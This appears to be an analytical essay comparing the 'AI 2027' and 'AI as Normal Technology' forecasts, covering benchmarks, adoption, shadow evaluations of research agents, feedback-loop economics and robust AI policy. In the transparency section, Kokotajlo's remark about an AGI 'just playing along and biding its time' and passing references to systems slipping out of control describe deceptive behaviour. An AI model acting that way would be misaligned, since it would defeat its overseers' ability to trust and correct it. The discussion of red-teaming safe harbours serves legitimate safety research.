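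This position is more precise than the one from 2025, and harder to refute. If a company announced next year that its AI had built its own successor, Narayanan could reply that the company had automated only the measurable kind of improvement, a distinction he drew beforehand. But efficiency is important in "AI 2027", which attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms. If AI halved the computing power needed to train a given model, the company could use the same chips to train a stronger one. The two sides disagree about whether enough gains of that sort would eventually produce a system with good research judgment.

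### Learning in the laboratory and learning from the world

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate slow feedback by comparing self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Cars improve through a similar loop. Better software lets them drive in more realistic conditions, the driving yields better data, and engineers use the data to improve the software. This process took more than two decades because nobody could safely speed it up by putting thousands of cars that still drove badly on the road.

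Alexander replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. If driving on real roads strictly limited how fast anyone could learn, it would limit teenagers too. He concludes that the problem is data efficiency, or how much a learner gets from each example. Current AI is bad at this, but he sees no reason why it should stay worse than people or stop improving once it matches them. He applies the same argument to knowledge of society, since ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day and a sufficiently efficient learner might learn a great deal from them.

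A commenter on the reply objected that a teenager learning to drive doesn't start from nothing. People learning to ride a motorcycle steer in a counterintuitive way without being taught, which suggests that the brain already has much of the machinery it needs. If that is right, ten hours at the wheel understates how much experience driving takes. That still wouldn't restore the speed limit, because engineers can also give a system a head start by training it on other things first.

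A stronger objection is that data efficiency reduces the number of examples a learner needs, but not the time each example takes to arrive. A very efficient AI might need one drug trial where a person would need five, but it would still have to wait for that trial. The AI also cannot study what nobody has recorded. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that much of what an organisation knows is tacit, and that privacy rules and commercial secrecy keep much of the rest from AI companies. They therefore expect the learning loops to run separately in each industry, and for complex tasks perhaps in each organisation.

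A new employee picks up tacit knowledge by working somewhere for a few months. An AI that could do the same would overcome much of this barrier, especially if its developer could then copy what it had learned. In his AI as Normal Technology keynote, Narayanan argued that people improve their mental picture of a problem while they work on it, which is why sleeping on it helps, and that today's AI systems can't. He found that researchers on continual learning focus mostly on stopping models from forgetting, and less on improving how models represent a problem. He presented these ideas as hypotheses that need testing.

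The argument from self-driving cars is weakest for AI research, the case that matters most to AI 2027, because most AI experiments run on computers and cause no accidents. Experiments still take time and computing power, and a model trained only on what computers can check may turn out poor at everything else. But a company trying to automate its own research needs far less outside permission than one trying to automate driving.

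### What a benchmark score predicts about a job

If AI research is the first job that matters, forecasters have to judge how close AI is to doing it, and the two groups interpret the benchmarks differently. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the tasks that are easiest to score are the least like professional work. Their example in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay is the bar exam. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of test takers, but the exam mostly tests remembering and applying legal knowledge, which language models do well. Preparing a court filing has no answer key because it involves strategy, on which good lawyers disagree.

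"AI as Normal Technology" also criticizes forecasts for relying on narrow outcomes. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question defined parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters tend to choose narrow outcomes because they need ones they can settle without argument.

The sharper dispute is over RE-Bench and HCAST, two benchmarks that the AI 2027 authors single out in the joint statement as evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. RE-Bench compares AI agents with human experts working under time limits on seven research-engineering problems in machine learning. HCAST is a collection of mostly software tasks that METR has timed skilled people doing.

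*AI 2027* has a better case here than it would with law, because part of an AI engineer's job is to improve a number, such as the speed of a training run, whereas lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several reports of AI agents doing this kind of work well. In one, agents searched automatically for faster ways to train a small language model and beat the human baseline. OpenAI also advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that the model's 81-page safety document does not mention this contribution.

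None of these results covers the parts of research that have no numerical score, such as choosing what to try, deciding what evidence would settle a question, or recognising that an approach has failed.

### Which users set the pace

The groups also disagree about how widely professionals already use AI. Alexander's reply for the AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. As a practising doctor in the San Francisco Bay Area, he finds the figure believable. He also cites a rise in lawyers' use of AI from 19% to 79% in one year. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in AI as Normal Technology that such figures combine very different uses. An American Medical Association survey also found that most doctors use AI, but it counted software that transcribes dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from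 11% the year before.

The two survey figures for doctors, 76% and 12%, are hard to reconcile. The surveys probably asked about different things, and perhaps reached different kinds of doctor. Measures of the whole population are also hard to interpret. "AI as Normal Technology" cites a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but this use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Alexander doubts that hours are the right measure, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. The popular chart of ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months is also poor evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that ChatGPT took about another year to reach 200 million, and that two months is too short for people to change how they work.

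Alexander also argues that the keenest users matter more than the average. Narayanan and Kapoor drew their evidence of slow adoption from places such as courts and hospitals. One of their examples is a hospital tool that missed two thirds of sepsis cases. Alexander replies that these are the most cautious buyers, and that doctors started using chatbots on their own without waiting for a hospital committee's approval. He thinks the only users who really matter to the story in "AI 2027" are the AI companies themselves, the government and the military. He expects AI companies to adopt each new model quickly because they face little regulation and know how to use the product.

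Early use by the keenest people settles less than Alexander suggests, because it is compatible with a slow effect on everyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all his figures about AI companies and still expect most firms to take decades to reorganise. They also point out that doctors face malpractice suits and professional rules, which discourage them from handing their decisions over to AI. The two groups' disagreement would have to be about what happens next, when a company tries to turn faster research into power over the rest of the economy. Alexander expects superintelligent AI to help by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape, but this assumes that the company already has superintelligent AI.

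### What tests of automated research have found

AI companies publish the most striking figures. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, with people still supervising. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that a person had to step in on more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours.

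Neither figure measures speed. If Claude's 26% were a share of working time, and that work now took no time, research would go only about 35% faster by Amdahl's law. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if people spend a lot of time checking its work. Still, the rise from almost nothing in six months is larger than one would expect at this stage from a forecast of gradual change over decades.

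Kirgis and colleagues tried to test what such figures leave out. They asked an AI agent to answer the central question of a paper that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. People who had worked on the paper then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The team calls this a shadow evaluation. The agent could not have memorised the unpublished answer, and the reviewers had spent months on the same problem.

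The team used two papers. One was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when data fed to a model have drifted from the model's expected inputs. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 of model use, separate credits for experiments, full access to a computer and the web, and six days, including a one-day extension.

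Both submissions failed clearly, scoring 2 (reject) and 1 (strong reject) on a scale from 1 to 6. The engineering went much better than most of the team had expected. The agents debugged rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers, although 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered the question beforehand had thought an agent would get stuck on errors it couldn't fix. The only technical problem the agents couldn't solve was a bug in the software that ran them.

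The agents were worst at judging their own progress. Their first hypotheses resembled the original authors' early ideas, but the agents dropped these ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tested six approaches within 14 hours, gave up on all six with 110 hours left before the original deadline, and wrote a paper arguing that no such approach could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called that inference "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

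The agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in some fifteen rounds of revision and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats. The reviewer's performance may give the AI 2027 authors some encouragement, because if AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, companies could use their verdicts as a training signal. But both of the agents' papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

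Kapoor and Narayanan belong to the five-person core team, and the paper discloses that members of that team are known for doubting that self-improvement will soon lead to runaway superintelligence. Stephan Rabanser, also on the core team, had worked on one of the two original papers. The reviewers were co-authors of the study and knew that AI had written the submissions. Kirgis and colleagues tried to limit bias by publishing the reviews, bringing in collaborators with other views and repeating one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. That agent found better data, but it used up its whole budget in just over two days and again produced no new contribution.

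The scores were so low that reviewer bias probably didn't decide the outcome. The small sample and the age of the models are more serious limits. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had restricted what it would do in frontier AI research. Kirgis and colleagues also don't know how much progress at AI companies depends on open-ended research. If METR's November estimate for Anthropic is close to correct, a company can roughly double its pace without agents that could pass this test.

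Narayanan argued in July that language models seemed "nowhere close" to great feats of human scientific creativity, apart from a few possible exceptions in narrow fields. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis appeared four months later. Although Alpöge steered the work, a computer could check the finished proof but not judge partial progress towards it, so the result makes it harder to treat everything a machine can verify as routine.

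### When a feedback loop runs away

Even a real doubling would not show that the process had become self-sustaining. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to tell whether it has. The paper maps AI progress as a network of effects, each with an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by 1%. Whether the network speeds up depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop.

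In a hypothetical example, a 1% improvement in AI makes research 0.8% more productive, and a 1% rise in research productivity makes the next AI 0.5% better. Multiplying 0.8 by 0.5 gives 0.4, so each gain in AI leads to another 0.4 times as large. An initial gain of 10% leads to a further 4%, then 1.6%, and the total levels off just under 17%. If the product were 0.5, the total would level off at twice the initial gain. Each round adds more than the last only if the product exceeds 1.

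Cunningham and colleagues' self-described back-of-the-envelope calculation suggests that the loops seem to be getting stronger but are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration. They also model the possibility that AI becomes very good at the benchmarks of AI research without improving much at other valuable work. This is close to Narayanan's distinction between measurable gains and creativity, though these economists have no stake in his essay. Two of them, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, work at METR, and in a METR note (2026) they complain that very different definitions of "recursive self-improvement" have caused a lot of confusion.

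A feedback loop can also work through money. In the economic model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, discoveries in one field make research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Together, these effects can offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The second effect makes the dispute about adoption matter more than Alexander allows, because AI that few firms use well will eventually bring in less money for research. Investors can fund research ahead of revenue for a while, and they have been doing so.

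How steep the curve could get is a separate question. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines growth in which a quantity would become infinite on a particular date, and finds it harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. The important variable is the generation time, which is how long it takes to go round the loop once. If each round takes at least a month, at most twelve fit into a year, and twelve finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one. For growth to become infinite by a particular date, the generation time would have to fall rapidly towards zero.

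Growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite on any date. For example, something could double in the first year, triple in the second, quadruple in the third, and so on. The result rules out the most extreme picture of an intelligence explosion but not the one in "AI 2027", which doesn't require infinite growth.

### Indicators that could separate the two futures

The signatories ended their joint statement by calling for metrics that would show which future is coming before it arrives, and said they were already working on some together. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier joined several efforts to identify the disagreements central to the debate, and they credited the Golden Gate Institute for AI with work on this. Narayanan and Kapoor care more about measuring the present than predicting the future, and they have argued that people might not know whether someone had built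 AGI even after the fact.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own first tool is HAL, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which began as a better way to run benchmarks on AI agents. In September 2025 they announced in AI as Normal Technology that they planned to turn it into an early warning system, which would alert the AI community when agents had crossed the ability thresholds needed for transformative effects in particular fields. They consider those thresholds necessary but not always sufficient. If agents crossed one and the field did not change, that would support their claim that other barriers matter, while rapid change would count against it.

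The second is CRUX, short for Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations, which also ran the shadow evaluations. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, introduce it as a project for testing agents on long, messy, real tasks. They study a few attempts closely instead of scoring hundreds automatically. They argue that benchmarks can understate as well as overstate what AI can do, partly because benchmark runs are usually short and cheap. In the first CRUX experiment, an agent built an iPhone app and published it on Apple's App Store. They report that the agent made two errors, one of which a person had to fix. The team had warned Apple a month before publishing that AI might flood the store with spam.

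CRUX launched with 17 researchers from universities, government, civil society and industry, including Helen Toner of CSET and Steve Newman of the Golden Gate Institute. Narayanan and Kapoor want "adversarial collaborators" on the core team for future evaluations. Kokotajlo, Lifland or Larsen, none of whom co-wrote either CRUX paper, would be an obvious choice, because the losing side would find it much harder to dismiss a test it had helped design.

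Choosing the indicator matters as much as measuring it. After Lifland and Kokotajlo put overall progress at about 65% of the pace in "AI 2027", an article in the newsletter Second Thoughts argued that the important figure was how much AI was accelerating its own development, which the forecasters themselves estimated at only 17% of what they had predicted. A commenter objected to a different part of the article, arguing that the extraordinary growth in AI revenue should far outweigh anecdotes about firms struggling with AI. By November, after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the same speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. It may really have risen that fast, but an indicator that moves from far behind the scenario to ahead of it within a year also needs better measurement.

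Narayanan and Kapoor have said that either recursive self-improvement or strong AGI in use within a decade would count against their view. The other entries in the table follow from each side's arguments.

| Observation | Whom it should move |
|---|---|
| Agents regularly produce open-ended AI research that the authors of the original papers would accept | Narayanan and Kapoor, who currently count this as an unsolved bottleneck |
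| A model learns an unfamiliar job within weeks, from the job itself | Narayanan and Kapoor, because it would get round much of the slow feedback from the world |
| Strong AGI is in use before about 2035 | Narayanan and Kapoor, who concede that their framework would have failed or lost its use |
| A company automates nearly all of its AI research and overall progress hardly speeds up | The AI 2027 authors, whose forecast depends on that step |
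| Data efficiency stays far below the human level through several generations of models | The AI 2027 authors, since Alexander's answer on driving assumes that it will improve |
| Agents pass demanding open-world tests in a field, but work there changes little for years | The AI 2027 authors on the economy, though less so on AI companies |

A sharp acceleration inside one company could show up within months if the company let outsiders measure it, but slow diffusion would take years to confirm. During those years, "AI 2027" could still be right that a sharp acceleration is coming, only later than it forecast. Full automation of research would probably be the most informative observation in the table, but in the "AI 2027" scenario, superintelligence follows it within months.

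## Why opposed forecasts can lead to the same policies

Someone who expects superintelligence by 2030 may want AI companies to report serious accidents because a report could be the first sign of a system slipping out of control. Someone who expects decades of gradual change may want the same reports to learn how products fail in ordinary use. Kapoor and colleagues rely on this kind of overlap when they call many actions sensible "in any possible future world". That phrase claims too much, because nobody can check a policy against every possible world. The five authors hold two very different views of the future between them, and they can say that the policies on their list look worthwhile from both.

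A policy is robust if it is worth adopting under each of the disputed futures. Narayanan and Kapoor set a slightly lower bar in "AI as Normal Technology". They prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. A harmless but useless rule would meet that bar, so "worth adopting" is the better standard.

### A worked example

Suppose only two futures are possible: a rapid one, in which "AI 2027" is broadly right, and a gradual one, in which "AI as Normal Technology" is. A government is considering whether to make AI companies publish safety information, and whether to adopt strict licensing, which would bar anyone from training a powerful model without permission. The numbers below are invented and show each policy's net benefit compared with doing nothing, in arbitrary units.

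| Policy (invented numbers) | Rapid future | Gradual future |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency rule | 6 − 1 = +5 | 3 − 1 = +2 |
| Strict licensing | +40 | −10 |

The transparency rule's benefits exceed its burden of 1 unit in both futures. Licensing is very valuable in the rapid future because it might prevent a disaster, but in the gradual future it does net harm by protecting big companies from competition and delaying useful products.

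The government needs a forecast to decide on licensing, but not on the transparency rule. If *p* is the probability of the rapid future, the expected value of licensing is 40*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 50*p* − 10, which is zero when *p* is 20%. In general, a policy that gains *G* in one future and loses *L* in the other breaks even when the probability of the first future is *L*/(*G* + *L*). A person who gives the rapid future a 50% chance would value licensing at +15, and a person who gives it 5% would value it at −7.5. They would value the transparency rule at +3.5 and about +2.2, so they could both vote for it despite their different forecasts.

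People who agree on *p* can still disagree about licensing, because the break-even point depends heavily on the payoffs. If licensing did 40 units of damage in the gradual future, the break-even point would rise to 50%. If it also backfired in the rapid future, licensing would not be justified at any value of *p*. Narayanan and Kapoor hold a similar view of nonproliferation, which they think could make catastrophic risks worse.

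### Policy under uncertainty in "AI as Normal Technology"

In Part IV of "AI as Normal Technology," Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of expected-value calculation for AI risk. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the deck. AI catastrophe has no comparable record or precise model, so estimates of its probability are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude. The value assigned to each outcome also depends on moral views. Some people count extinction as an almost unlimited loss because it rules out all future lives. If preventing extinction had infinite value, the break-even probability would be zero, and any chance of success, however small, would justify any licensing regime.

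They don't think compromise will work either. Releasing models openly makes society more resilient if AI is a normal technology, but it could also release a superintelligence that nobody can control. Keeping AI in a few hands might contain a superintelligence, but it concentrates power in the meantime. A moderately strict licensing regime could easily do both kinds of harm, because its paperwork could entrench the largest companies while gaps in its rules let a dangerous system through.

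Licensing also restricts people's freedom, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their experience, this principle motivated many of the scholars who opposed California's AI safety bill in 2024. The principle is less decisive than it looks, because someone who takes "AI 2027" seriously could also reasonably object to being exposed to a risk of extinction on the basis of Narayanan and Kapoor's beliefs.

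Narayanan and Kapoor prefer robust policies and treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in itself. They distinguish risks by whether more evidence can settle them. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then settled the question. More measurement would probably not settle an analyst's 10% estimate of nuclear war over the next decade, because the outcome depends on events that nobody can foresee. Narayanan and Kapoor think catastrophic misalignment is more like the asteroid, since research might show that the true risk is zero.

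They therefore want governments to fund research on questions such as how criminals and other attackers actually use AI. The AI Incident Database draws on news reports, so it mostly contains incidents that journalists found newsworthy. They also want governments to monitor AI use and failures, tell researchers what evidence would help them make decisions, and consider how any AI policy would affect how much evidence is available. Concern for evidence can favour either side in the dispute over open models. Outside researchers can study an open-weight model more easily, but a company can more easily monitor how people use a model it keeps on its own servers.

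The invented numbers can be used to estimate roughly what such evidence is worth. At a 20% chance of the rapid future, a government that could adopt only one of the two policies would choose the transparency rule, with an expected value of 2.6. If it could learn in advance which future it was in, it would choose licensing in the rapid future and transparency in the gradual one, raising the expected value to 9.6. The knowledge would therefore be worth 7 units, more than the transparency rule itself. But it would be worth nothing if it arrived too late for licensing to work, which is a serious risk if events move as fast as in "AI 2027".

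Narayanan and Kapoor's list of "no regret" measures includes transparency requirements, technical expertise in government, early warning systems, legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers, and reporting of harmful incidents. Most of these reappeared in the joint statement seven months later, so Narayanan and Kapoor conceded very little in the policy half of the statement.

"AI as Normal Technology" also recommends some measures that fail its own test, that a policy should do no harm if the forecast behind it is wrong. These include open model releases and having several regulators compete instead of putting one in charge. The paper acknowledges that these might make a superintelligence harder to control, and it asks policymakers to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. A government could later put one regulator in charge, but it can't recall an open-weight model once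 people have downloaded it.

### Three other searches for common ground

In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) at RAND, a US policy institute, identify two prerequisites for any good outcome, each of which depends on the other. People must keep meaningful agency while living alongside AI, and the world must have security arrangements stable enough to make that possible. Yuan (2026), who introduced a Chinese version of the paper for a research centre at Fudan University, was most struck by its claim that the United States and China share an interest in keeping their capacity for self-determination.

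That may be a good basis for talks, but goals this broad don't help much in choosing between policies, because supporters of a transparency rule and supporters of strict licensing could both say they were protecting human agency. The clearest link to the joint statement is point 7, on keeping important decisions out of AI's hands. Another RAND proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), is a little more specific. It sets aside both winning the race to advanced AI and slowing it down, and gives priority to avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes and to keeping as many options open as possible.

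The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used a more formal method. For CFG's *AI Preparedness*, seven staff members assessed more than forty candidate policies against five scenarios. In one, AI progress levels off, and in another, AI automates its own improvement. The other three involve a few dominant companies, an arms race between the United States and China, and international cooperation after a major incident or credible evidence of catastrophic risk. The evaluators rated each policy for urgency, political feasibility and difficulty, looked for scenarios in which it could backfire, voted for their ten favourites, and kept twenty policies. If at least three evaluators saw serious downsides in particular scenarios, the group flagged the policy as potentially controversial but did not automatically drop it.

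This is a much wider test than comparing two futures, but all seven evaluators came from one organisation, and CFG warns that their scores are subjective. They also judged policies by whether they would strengthen Europe. Faster permits for data centres, for example, could help Europe in all five scenarios and still make the world more dangerous in the one where AI automates its own improvement. CFG advises governments not to pick single items from the list, because the policies depend on one another. That advice is in tension with the search for robust policies, because political opposition to any one policy could block the whole package.

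The third list comes from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. Employees of AI companies had published an open letter asking governments to "pace" frontier AI development, and the institute's researchers were not certain that the benefits of pacing would outweigh the downsides. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues therefore looked for preparations that would make sense either way. Each measure had to target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and to slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. It also had to be cheap or clearly useful even if automated research never became dangerous. It could not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulatory apparatus that was likely to be misused.

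| Measure in the joint statement | Counterpart in CFG | Counterpart in Fist and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency from AI developers | Promote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as a global baseline | Legal duties on risk management and incidents; voluntary disclosure of research trends |
| Whistleblower protections | No separate option | Legislation in Congress |
| Technical expertise in government | Hire experts at close to industry pay | At least $84 million a year for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
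| Alignment research | Much more public funding for safety science | Government contracts that could pay for alignment teams' computing |
| AI for defence | AI-powered cyber defence of critical infrastructure | AI that finds and fixes flaws in open-source software |

The overlap is greatest on government expertise, which CFG rates as critical in nearly all its scenarios. The overlap is some evidence for the signatories' claim, since people with different methods and aims arrived at similar measures. But these groups read much of the same literature, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had no such connection.

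Both think tanks also want research on ways to verify how other countries use their AI chips, which isn't in the joint statement. The sharpest conflict is over export controls. Fist and colleagues want the United States to tighten its controls on AI chips and the equipment for making them, and they consider this low-regret. Narayanan and Kapoor list export controls as an example of nonproliferation, an approach they want policymakers to reject. So whether a policy is "low-regret" depends on whose account of its downsides a reader accepts, as well as on how AI develops.

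### Objections to the shared measures

If "AI 2027" is right, measures light enough for everyone to accept may be far too weak. In the invented example, the transparency rule brings 5 units in the rapid future, where licensing would have brought 40. Decision theorists call this shortfall of 35 units "regret". Licensing in the gradual future leaves a regret of only 12, the difference between −10 and +2. A government that had to choose one and wanted to minimize its largest possible regret would therefore choose licensing. Fist and colleagues use "low-regret" more narrowly, to cover the regret of acting needlessly but not of doing too little.

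The usual reply is that modest measures prepare for stronger ones. Fist and colleagues think their preferred way of pacing AI will be impossible without preparation now. It would involve setting risk thresholds in advance and, if AI crosses one, moving researchers and computing power into safety work and into spreading existing AI. CFG similarly argues that nobody could build the necessary capacity fast enough once AI was improving itself. This seems right, and the signatories don't claim that their shared measures would be enough. But preparation only helps if a government can act on it, and a government could have excellent information as the "AI 2027" scenario happened but no legal power to intervene.

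People can also agree on the name of a policy but disagree about what it involves. Kapoor and colleagues want independent auditors to evaluate AI systems regularly, both during training and at the end of it, but they don't say what should happen if a system fails. An auditor who publishes a critical report provides transparency, while one who can stop a training run is close to a licensing authority. As audits get stricter, the policy moves from the top row of the invented table towards the bottom one, and the two sides may no longer agree on it.

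There is some disagreement even about disclosure. The signatories want information about the latest capability trends to reach the public quickly, but Fist and colleagues oppose any legal duty to publish it. Narayanan and Kapoor offer a partial reply in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They think the bargaining over transparency is mostly between the industry and everyone else, and has little to do with beliefs about superintelligence. That is plausible for reporting rules, but much less so for a power to halt training.

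A third worry is that regulation has greater downsides than either camp expects. If the transparency rule's downsides came to 4 units instead of 1, it would have a net loss of one unit in the gradual future and no longer be robust. It would then need a 33% chance of the rapid future to break even. Fist and colleagues include misuse of regulation among their five tests, with the example of rules that concentrate power in a few companies. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that rules can fix categories too early. A law that labels all of insurance "high-risk", for instance, might treat software that reads scanned forms like software that decides claims.

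"AI as Normal Technology" also points out that regulation can speed up adoption. The US ESIGN Act of 2000 made electronic signatures legally valid, which helped people trust online transactions, and clear federal rules for small drones in 2016 led to a rapid rise in their use. But both rules removed a legal doubt that was holding people back. A duty to publish safety reports might do that for some of an AI company's customers, though probably not for the company that has to write them.

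Narayanan and Kapoor argue in "AI as Normal Technology" that a political system unable to pass the easy measures is unlikely to pass radical ones. They are responding to people who consider the shared list too timid. Their argument makes sense for policies that need skilled administration, such as licensing, but is less convincing for blunt ones. Fist and colleagues report that fourteen US states are considering moratoriums on new data centres, that New York has already paused permits for the largest ones, and that several senators have proposed a federal ban. They fear that a backlash against AI will produce more measures like these. A legislature can stop a building project without any expertise in AI, so failure to pass the easy measures might lead to badly designed radical policies rather than to none.

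## Transparency, audits and whistleblower protections

Point 8 of the joint statement contains most of the easy measures. Kapoor and colleagues want frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, to be open about their safety measures and publish detailed reports on why they believe their systems are safe. They also want independent auditors, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and safe harbours, promises or rules that protect good-faith outside researchers from legal action or loss of access. They are firmest about safety measures, which developers "should be required" to disclose. They write only that developers "should release" the detailed reports, which could be voluntary.

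California enacted part of this list six weeks before the joint statement. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, and members of Congress have spent much of 2026 debating whether to override all three.

### What developers would disclose

Kokotajlo had worked out a similar agreement before. In October 2024, he and Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, published four proposals in *Time*. Ball was known for criticising SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor had just vetoed. Nathan Labenz summarised the proposals when he interviewed both men for The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*. Developers would disclose important new capabilities they observe during training. They would also publish their model spec, which sets out how they want a model to behave, and their risk analyses and safety cases. The last proposal was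 to protect whistleblowers along the lines of the vetoed bill.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer might argue that its model cannot help anyone carry out a serious cyberattack, because skilled testers spent a month trying to make it do so and failed. Outsiders can challenge the specifics of this argument, which they couldn't do with a bare assurance that the model is safe. For example, they could object that real attackers would have longer than a month, or that the testers lacked an important tool.

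The timing of disclosure matters more in "AI 2027" than in "AI as Normal Technology". In the "AI 2027" scenario, the most dangerous models work inside the company before any customer sees them, so a report published with the product would come too late. Kokotajlo told Labenz that if one of OpenAI's training runs succeeded in producing AGI, the company might end up with a system that was "just playing along and biding its time". He also wanted people to ask who would control such a system and what they would do with the power. If the company really trained the model on its published model spec, the spec would help a little with the question of control, because readers could see whose instructions the model should follow.

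Ball arrived at the same proposals, though his expectations about AI are much closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's. He thinks some of the hype and some of the alarm are overblown because institutions adopt technology more slowly than people expect, even people who allow for delay. Kokotajlo acknowledged a similar error in his 2021 forecast, "What 2026 Looks Like", which overestimated AI propaganda and censorship because he assumed that someone would soon do whatever became technically possible. Ball is also wary of regulation, and warned that any rule is very likely to worsen the problem it addresses in some important way. Disclosure rules probably suited him because they leave companies free to decide how to build their models.

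Narayanan and Kapoor initially asked for a different kind of information. "Generative AI companies must publish transparency reports", their 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, called for figures on how people use generative AI products and how often that use does harm, much as social media companies report on the content they remove. The request follows from their view that risks arise in deployment. Kapoor also helped create the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which in 2023 scored ten developers on 100 indicators of openness. The best score was 54 and the average was 37.

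The joint statement is closer to Kokotajlo and Ball's list. In point 11 the signatories ask companies to tell the public about capability trends, the guidelines they try to instil in their models, their techniques for alignment and control, and related safety incidents and test results. They don't ask for data on everyday use, though it would help settle the two camps' argument about how fast AI is spreading.

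### Audits during training and after it

The signatories want audits during training as well as at the end of it. A final audit can inform the decision to release a model, but by then the developer's staff may have been using earlier versions for months, perhaps to help build the next model. "AI 2027" describes the danger as beginning with this internal use. Narayanan and Kapoor have less reason to care about the exact timing. For them, an audit provides evidence about a product from someone who isn't selling it.

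People use the word "audit" for two different jobs. A compliance auditor checks whether a company did what it promised, while a safety auditor checks whether the system is dangerous. Suppose a developer promises to spend a week testing each new model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The compliance auditor would confirm that the week of testing took place, while the safety auditor would ask whether a week was long enough and run their own tests. A company that promised very little could pass the compliance audit with an unsafe model.

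Point 8 describes a safety audit. Illinois, the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers, requires something closer to a compliance audit. Auditors must determine whether developers follow their own stated protocols, according to the law firm Akerman. But the law also regulates auditors' access to the company and requires publication of the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, so outsiders will at least learn whether developers followed those protocols.

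Some people other than the signatories also want mandatory testing. Labenz liked the four 2024 proposals but doubted that companies would consistently follow disclosure rules in good faith, so he wanted mandatory third-party testing as well. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also proposed mandatory third-party testing (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). He was responding to an executive order that had only asked developers to submit their models for voluntary government review.

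### Safe harbours for outside researchers

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. To find out whether a chatbot will help with fraud, for example, an outside researcher has to ask it to. Companies' terms of service usually forbid such requests, so the company can close the researcher's account or, in principle, sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Longpre, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, proposed that companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue over good-faith research that followed its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend researchers' accounts for such work.

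The promise about accounts is probably the more useful of the two in practice, because a company can close an account in seconds and end a researcher's study without going to court. It is also harder to keep, because a researcher and a fraudster may type the same request. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggested that companies could let independent institutions, such as universities, vet researchers in advance, or could give suspended researchers a proper appeal. Either measure would also make it harder for a company to grant access only to researchers it expected to report favorably.

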